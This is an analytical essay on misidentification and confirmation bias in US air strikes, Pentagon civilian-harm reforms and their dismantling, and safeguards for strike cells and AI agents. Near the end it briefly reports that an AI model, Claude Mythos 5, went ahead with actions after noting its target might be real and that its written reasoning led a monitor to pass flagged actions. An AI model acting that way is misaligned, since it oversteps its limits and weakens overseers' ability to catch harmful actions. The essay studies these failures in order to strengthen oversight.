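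In November 2016 a task force reasoned about secondary explosions as officials later did about the fireball in Kabul. It had heard of an explosives factory north of Raqqa and seen white bags that it took for ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck from the compound, observed secondary explosions, and used those and the bags to get approval for strikes on three buildings. The military's own review contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence. The explosions helped justify the next strikes, whereas the fireball in Kabul only helped officials defend a strike that was already over.

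The clearest example of surveillance that was bound to confirm its premise comes from Mosul, Iraq. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) investigates a September 2015 strike on the homes of two brothers, Basim and Mohannad Razzo, which killed four members of their family. The coalition had intelligence that the houses were an ISIS command centre, possibly because ISIS had once occupied a building next door. A drone then filmed the houses for 95 minutes over three days.

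In its report, the coalition conceded that the footage showed "no overtly nefarious activity". It explained the absence of weapons by noting that ISIS did not obviously brandish them, and it treated men opening a gate for a guest as consistent with a headquarters. It also recorded that no women or children had appeared outdoors, but women in ISIS territory seldom went out, and the drone had filmed mostly in the afternoon heat. Each observation was about as likely at a family home as at a headquarters, so the 95 minutes of footage should not have changed the coalition's confidence. The case combined an outdated label, as at Minab, with a biased reading of new video, as in Kabul.

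Official figures may understate how common such errors were. The military recorded misidentification in only 4 per cent of the cases that The New York Times studied. The newspaper found that it was a major factor at 17 per cent of the strike sites it visited, and that it accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries across all the sites visited. Misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance, which is a reason to doubt General Said's view that the lessons of Kabul apply only to hurried self-defence strikes. The sites were not a random sample, but visitors can learn who lived there, which video often cannot show.

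### Only failures get investigated

Every case in the table ends in a mistake because armed forces rarely hold public inquiries into strikes that hit the right target. The table therefore cannot show how often long surveillance misleads people, or that explaining away contrary signs leads to errors. Real insurgents also carry shopping and give people lifts, so crews may dismiss the same details before correct strikes. If crews dismissed some innocent-looking detail in 80 per cent of wrong strikes and 80 per cent of correct ones, a dismissed detail would have a likelihood ratio of one and so would be no evidence of error.

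Khan and Gopal came closer to an unselected sample. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes they could identify from the period of ISIS rule in three areas of northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained. One in five of the strikes had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied about one in 157. They found no discernible ISIS target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians, or roughly one in ten of all the strikes.

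Coalition analysts matched only 30 of the 103 sites closely to their own records, and the rest could include Iraqi air strikes. Six of those 30 had killed civilians, which is again one in five, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 37 per cent. A strike with no target nearby is not always a misidentification. In one case, an informant had correctly reported a mortar, but ISIS had moved it before the bombs fell. The sample does not include how long anyone had watched each site, so it cannot show whether longer surveillance made errors more or less likely.

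Unsuccessful strikes are overrepresented among public inquiries, but many never get an inquiry. In an interview with Airwars, Khan said the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 civilian deaths in the sample. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) suggests that this is partly because officers who judged the risk to civilians to be low before a strike see little point in searching for casualties afterwards. The military may therefore list a strike as correct only because nobody checked it.

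### Hindsight

Reviewers who know that children died will look for children. In the Kabul case, two separate reviews found the child that the strike cell had missed, according to NZ Herald. Knowing the outcome also changes how reviewers interpret details, such as Ahmadi dropping off passengers in the afternoon.

Some of the evidence avoids this problem because people or instruments recorded it before the outcome. The screener at Uruzgan typed that the convoy was too far to be flanking. An analyst noted the changes at the Minab school seven years before the missiles hit it. The tapes from the Vincennes recorded a climb, and the Kunduz crew saw their coordinates lead to a different building. These observations are better grounds for criticism than the laptop bag or the child in the courtyard.

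Said also told reporters that the bombing three days earlier had put operators on high alert and contributed to their confirmation bias, as Stars and Stripes reported, and that it would be inappropriate to judge them without considering this. That is fair to the operators, but white Corollas were as common as before the bombing, so fear of another bomb gave them no better reason to be sure of this one.

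A fair test of hindsight would mix video from wrong and correct strikes and show it to analysts who do not know which is which, on the same screens and at the same speed as the original crews saw it. If the analysts flagged signs of innocence just as often in the correct strikes, the clues that now look obvious were poor ones.

### Watching longer also prevents strikes

Many of the errors in the US archive came from too little observation. Analysts sometimes scanned for as little as 11 seconds before deciding that no civilians were present. Before strikes in Tabqa, Syria, that killed at least ten civilians in March 2017, the military had one minute of video of one target and less than two minutes of another. In Mosul the same month, operators twice aborted a weapon release because civilians had come into view. They later fired and killed a man pushing a cart, but if they had not watched for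 those minutes, they could have killed others first.

Troops in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria developed a practice called tactical patience, in which they took extra time to confirm the target and look for civilians if friendly forces were safe enough. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering this practice. The Uruzgan case also partly supports waiting, because the extra hours gave a new shift in Kandahar time to find an alternative to a strike, although the commander did not hear of it in time.

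The objection is correct about failures to detect civilians, which were a factor in 37 per cent of the acknowledged cases that The New York Times checked on the ground. That is more than twice the share it attributed to misidentification at the sites it visited. Longer observation helps most when it can reveal something new, such as a family returning home or a pedestrian turning a corner.

Longer surveillance helps less when the people inside a building stay out of sight. Lewis and colleagues point out that watching the outside of a building for hours without seeing anyone does not establish that it is empty, because women and children in particular may stay indoors. In Afghanistan, women and children made up a higher proportion of casualties in attacks on buildings than in attacks on other targets. If nine out of ten occupied houses would show no movement during an hour's watch, then an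 hour of stillness favours an empty house by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. A second hour adds little if the family is staying indoors for the same reason as in the first.

Rabin and Schrag similarly argue against treating hours of observation as proof, not against observing. In their model, even a biased observer is right more often than not, and one whose bias is below the threshold eventually corrects every mistake.

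### Data that would decide the question

An armed force could find out how well its teams' confidence matches reality only if it kept records of every target they seriously considered, including those correctly struck and those where the strike was cancelled. For each target, the team would write down at set times how sure it was, before anyone knew the result. It would also record how long it had watched, which observations had counted against the identification and what it had done about them. Independent investigators would later establish who or what had been there.

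The worry about long surveillance would be largely mistaken if teams that reported 90 per cent confidence after eight hours were right about 90 per cent of the time. But if they were right no more often than teams that stopped after one hour at 70 per cent confidence, the extra watching would have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

Cancelled strikes matter because any mistakes that patience prevented would be among them. Their number alone would prove little, since a team may also cancel when a real insurgent drives out of sight. Investigators would have to learn whether the people spared were civilians and why the team cancelled. The record would support the objection if new evidence caused many of the cancellations, but not if teams cancelled mostly because they ran out of fuel or the target went indoors.

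Teams probably watch the hardest targets longest, so if long watches had more errors than short ones, the difficulty of the targets might be the only reason. A better test would compare uninterrupted watches with those cut short more or less at random by something unrelated to the target, such as cloud, a mechanical fault or an aircraft being needed elsewhere.

Investigators could study enough strikes to compare error rates. They would need about 430 strikes in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. US forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan in about five years, and two journalists visited nearly 150 sites in 14 months.

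The causes of errors are hard to count from the existing archive because its forms have no specific boxes for them. In the 1,311 assessments that The New York Times received, investigators visited the site of a strike once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. The drone footage of the Razzo houses no longer existed when investigators asked for it, because of what the coalition called an equipment error.

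## Safeguards against confident misidentification, from strike cells to AI agents

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced it would start collecting the kind of data earlier investigators had lacked. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) proposed a single database that would keep operational records whether or not anyone had reported civilian harm. The plan had 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. One objective dealt entirely with misidentification and the biases that contribute to it.

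### The plan and the instruction

The plan required the military's regional and specialist commands to write red-team procedures, train people before deployment to resist confirmation bias, and publish policies on positive identification. Eight commands would each get two red-team staff at first and four later, and the Army would open a school to train them. The main intelligence databases would also include the locations and movements of aid organisations. A strike cell with that information might have recognised the aid organisation's office where Zemari Ahmadi's car spent nearly half of the day it was struck.

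A December 2023 instruction made much of this standing policy for the whole department (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). The Pentagon's internal watchdog later evaluated the results (Department of Defense OIG, 2026). The red-team school held its first course from August to October 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own bias training. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the evaluation gives both numbers). The database was officially on schedule, but people who tested it had found it unusable.

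The Joint Staff had added common terms for confidence throughout its manuals, but it never set how confident an officer must be to declare positive identification. It objected that the plan had asked only for common terms. That is a fair reading of the relevant action, but it leaves "reasonable certainty" as vague as before. The Department of Defense OIG's *Management Advisory* on targeting terms, issued 16 days before the Minab strike, is classified.

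In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon decide how to measure whether the plan was working. The Pentagon disagreed, so there is no official figure for how many mistakes the new red teams prevented.

### The shepherd in Qorqanya

On 3 May 2023 a US drone killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a former bricklayer, while he tended his sheep in north-western Syria. U.S. Central Command announced that it had struck a senior al-Qaeda leader. Within 90 minutes of the strike, the White Helmets, a rescue group, had publicly named Masto as a civilian, according to a timeline from Senator Warren's office. Central Command ordered a formal investigation a month later, after doubts had grown about the victim's identity. According to Airwars, one US official said "we are no longer confident" that the victim was a senior al-Qaeda figure.

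In its *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), CENTCOM conceded the misidentification but held that the strike was lawful. It withheld many of its facts and findings because they involve classified information. The investigation recommended no action against anyone, according to CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian* (2024). In The Washington Post's *US forces thought they killed a terrorist in Syria* (2024), a defence official blamed "confirmation bias and insufficient red teaming".

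The strike happened before most of the reforms existed. The red-team school had not opened, the instruction was seven months away, and the commands had until the end of September to write their red-team procedures. The case shows that the Pentagon was slow to apply a lesson from Kabul, but it provides little evidence about whether a good red team would have saved Masto.

The Masto case is better evidence on whether more time would have prevented the Kabul strike. The official said US forces had tracked Masto "for some time", and neighbours remembered aircraft overhead for about two weeks. His family said he stayed close to home except to visit his mosque. This was the routine of a retired man who kept sheep, but analysts who already believed he was a fugitive could have taken it as a sign that he was hiding. Central Command has not published how the analysts interpreted it, and the aircraft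 may have been watching other people for part of that time.

### What the Pentagon cut

The Trump administration began dismantling the programme in early 2025. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered commanders a choice of a 65 per cent staff cut, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine commands chose the staff cut, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Central Command had an interest in keeping its staff, but it wrote the warning a year before Minab, so the warning was not hindsight.

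The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command kept one person out of 16, after saying it needed at least nine. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub for research and training, fell from 40 staff to nine. It also reports that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that officials also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

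The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, maintains that it continued to operate the Center, which federal law requires. The inspector general doubted that the department could still carry out its own civilian-harm policy, which the law also requires. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. Commanders supported the proposal, but as of early December there is no known report that Hegseth has approved it. The United States co-founded a multinational group on protecting civilians but sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

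The cuts' effect on civilian deaths is hard to measure. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, excluding attacks on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica attributes all 153 to that spring's air campaign in Yemen, and most of them to two strikes. A year with a large bombing campaign would probably have had more civilian deaths than a quiet year, even with a full staff.

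### Do the methods against bias work?

Intelligence agencies have taught methods against confirmation bias for decades. The best known is CIA veteran Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Ahmadi's laptop bag would have fitted both "bomber" and "office worker", so the analyst would have set it aside as useless for choosing between them.

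Results with real analysts have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, trained half of a group of 50 analysts in the method, then gave all 50 a problem with a known correct probability. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias. The two papers probably describe the same 50 analysts, so they count as roughly one trial. Whitesmith (2019) found no significant effect on confirmation bias. Lehner and colleagues (2008) had earlier found that the method reduced bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis.

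Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would help less in a strike cell where everyone has heard the same tip and watched the same video.

Devil's advocates have a mixed record too. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that groups made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people told to disagree. The screener at Uruzgan really disagreed, but nobody passed her view to the ground commander. Letting her speak to him directly might have helped more than appointing a critic.

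Short training may also help. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested students with a business case based on the Challenger space shuttle launch, without telling them that the case measured bias. Students who had already played a training game chose the biased solution less often. None of these trials involved people watching live video for hours, so their results may not carry over to a strike cell.

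### Checks on the evidence

Before a consequential act, an AI system that gathers evidence can do what people under pressure skip: record where each item came from and which earlier conclusion it depends on, and count copies only once. In Kabul, such a record would have linked the bag, the jugs and the man in the courtyard to the stop at 8:52. The system could then have reassessed the rest of the day without that stop. The record would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had almost no evidence beyond one classification. Keeping these records takes little computation, but too blunt a rule discards real corroboration, as Shao and colleagues saw when they told strong models to count only the first report from each source. Discarding real corroboration in a strike cell would let some attackers go.

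**Dates and rechecking.** Every label needs the date when someone last examined the target itself, and copying the record must not reset that date. If the date is too old, the system should block strikes on the target until someone checks the label against a recent image. A warning is not enough, because senior officers reportedly ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. This rule would have been more likely to prevent that strike than the one at Uruzgan, where the observations were only minutes or hours old. Staff can recheck buildings in peacetime, so the checks need not take up time during a war. If cloud prevents a recent image of a missile launcher, however, the launcher could fire while the block is in place.

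**Starting odds.** Before anyone starts watching, the team should write down roughly how many innocent people, cars or buildings would fit the same tip. In Kabul, even a rough range would have shown how much the case depended on this number, which nobody is known to have estimated. It would not have helped at Minab, where planners relied on a label. The estimate takes minutes, but if it puts the starting odds of a correct match far too low, the team could dismiss a good tip.

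A team can decide in advance what evidence would disprove an identification. At Uruzgan, the team could have agreed at the start that an attacking force would turn towards Khod, and that they would drop the identification if the vehicles passed every road leading there. The screener noticed that the vehicles had done this, but by then her colleagues had a theory that they were flanking. The rule would have helped less in Masto's case, because a leader in hiding and a shepherd might both stay at home. A team that can't name any such evidence at least learns that more of the same video won't settle the question. An enemy who learns the criteria can exploit them by driving away and circling back.

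A separate program, rather than the AI agent itself, should enforce this rule by stopping the action when the agreed evidence appears. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Mythos 5 often went ahead even after writing that its target might be real.

### Checks by other people and programs

A second reviewer is most useful when they see the raw data before the first reviewer's conclusion. Someone who saw recent images of the Minab school without its label would probably have asked about the playground. Similarly, fresh copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the output from its 2026 run as real, which the original had almost never done. But a copy has the same training as the original and may make some of the same errors, so a different model or a person would be more independent.

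This check would have failed at Kunduz, where the gunship could not transmit its video. It also takes a second analyst's time, and a reviewer without context can miss a real threat, such as a harmless-looking parcel from a known bomb-maker. The reviewer should therefore write down a judgement first, then read the intelligence and explain any change of mind.

Doubts about an identification also need to be passed on at each handoff. A system could attach the evidence against an identification to every message and let only the person who reported that evidence remove it. At Uruzgan, the ground commander would then have read that the convoy seemed to be leaving. The Patriot crew would have had no doubts to pass on, since none of them is known to have questioned the missile label. This would make messages longer, and a commander who receives twenty caveats may stop reading them or hesitate over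 a real attack. The evidence should therefore be specific, such as "one child, seen at 05:36", because the Uruzgan crew weakened that report by adding the word "possible".

### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause before an irreversible step helps only if someone uses it to get new information. At Kunduz, the gunship crew could have waited for headquarters to compare their coordinates with the no-strike list. In Gaza, the strike cell could have identified the second and third cars again, as its rules required. At Minab, a pause would only have delayed the missiles unless someone had looked at the building again.

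Suppose a team is 80 per cent sure of its target, and a two-minute check would catch 40 per cent of mistaken identifications. The check prevents a wrong strike with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$$

If a real target has a 5 per cent chance of escaping or attacking during those two minutes, the check loses a real target with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$$

If both outcomes are equally bad, the team should wait unless the chance of losing a real target is above 10 per cent, in which case it should fire. The Patriot crew faced a risk far above 10 per cent because the supposed missile was about a minute away. The risk is usually far lower for an AI agent in a 34-hour security exercise, and its operators could have discovered during a short pause that the internet connection was open.

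### Why a human signature is a weak check

Many rules for dangerous software require a person to approve the action. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and an officer sees a one-page summary of each. If the wrong ones look just like the right ones on paper, he might reject five at random. The 95 he approves will include 9.5 wrong ones on average, so the expected error rate will still be 10 per cent, and his approval will add no evidence that a target is correct.

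The reviewer judges targets better if the summary includes information that differs between right and wrong targets, such as the date of the last image or the best evidence against the identification. Explanations can make the reviewer's judgment worse. Similarly, Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to pass most of the actions it would otherwise have flagged.

Frequent requests for approval also tire people. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the rate does not prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request get little practice at spotting the ones they should refuse.

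### Current rules for weapons and agents

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, and "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "reasonable certainty". The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets generally falls outside it. People chose the Minab target and launched the missiles, so the strike could have fully complied with the directive.

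The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military systems but covers software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because a second person who reads the same summary adds little. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular audits of whether that oversight works. An organisation could do this by inserting known false cases and counting how many the approvers catch.

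Marguiles argues that reducing civilian harm takes better technology, such as high-resolution video and AI, as well as better habits and procedures. The safeguards fit that view because software can do most of the recording and comparing while people focus on the doubtful cases.

### The argument for speed

Armed forces have a serious reason to resist extra checks. A launcher that survives five more minutes may fire at a city, and troops under attack may die while a lawyer reviews a strike. General Said made this argument about Kabul when he asked reporters to imagine the bomb had been real. Commanders may also hope that a faster campaign will end a war sooner and so spare civilians. Hegseth has promised his generals an end to "overbearing rules of engagement".

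But striking the wrong person also leaves the intended target alive. When US forces mistook Masto for a militant, the militant escaped. Central Command used this reasoning in 2025 to defend the civilian-harm programme, telling Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

Which side is right in a given case depends on how much the checks slow the work. Suppose a fast team strikes ten targets an hour and identifies 80 per cent of them correctly. It hits eight real targets and two wrong ones. A team whose checks raise its accuracy to 95 per cent but reduce it to nine strikes an hour hits about 8.6 real targets and 0.4 wrong ones, which is better on both counts. If the checks reduce it to six strikes, it hits 5.7 real targets and 0.3 wrong ones, and the commander has to decide whether 2.3 more real targets are worth 1.7 more mistakes. They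 may be worth it when the targets are launchers about to fire. When the targets are buildings that have stood in the same place for a decade, the team can do the checks beforehand and lose very little.
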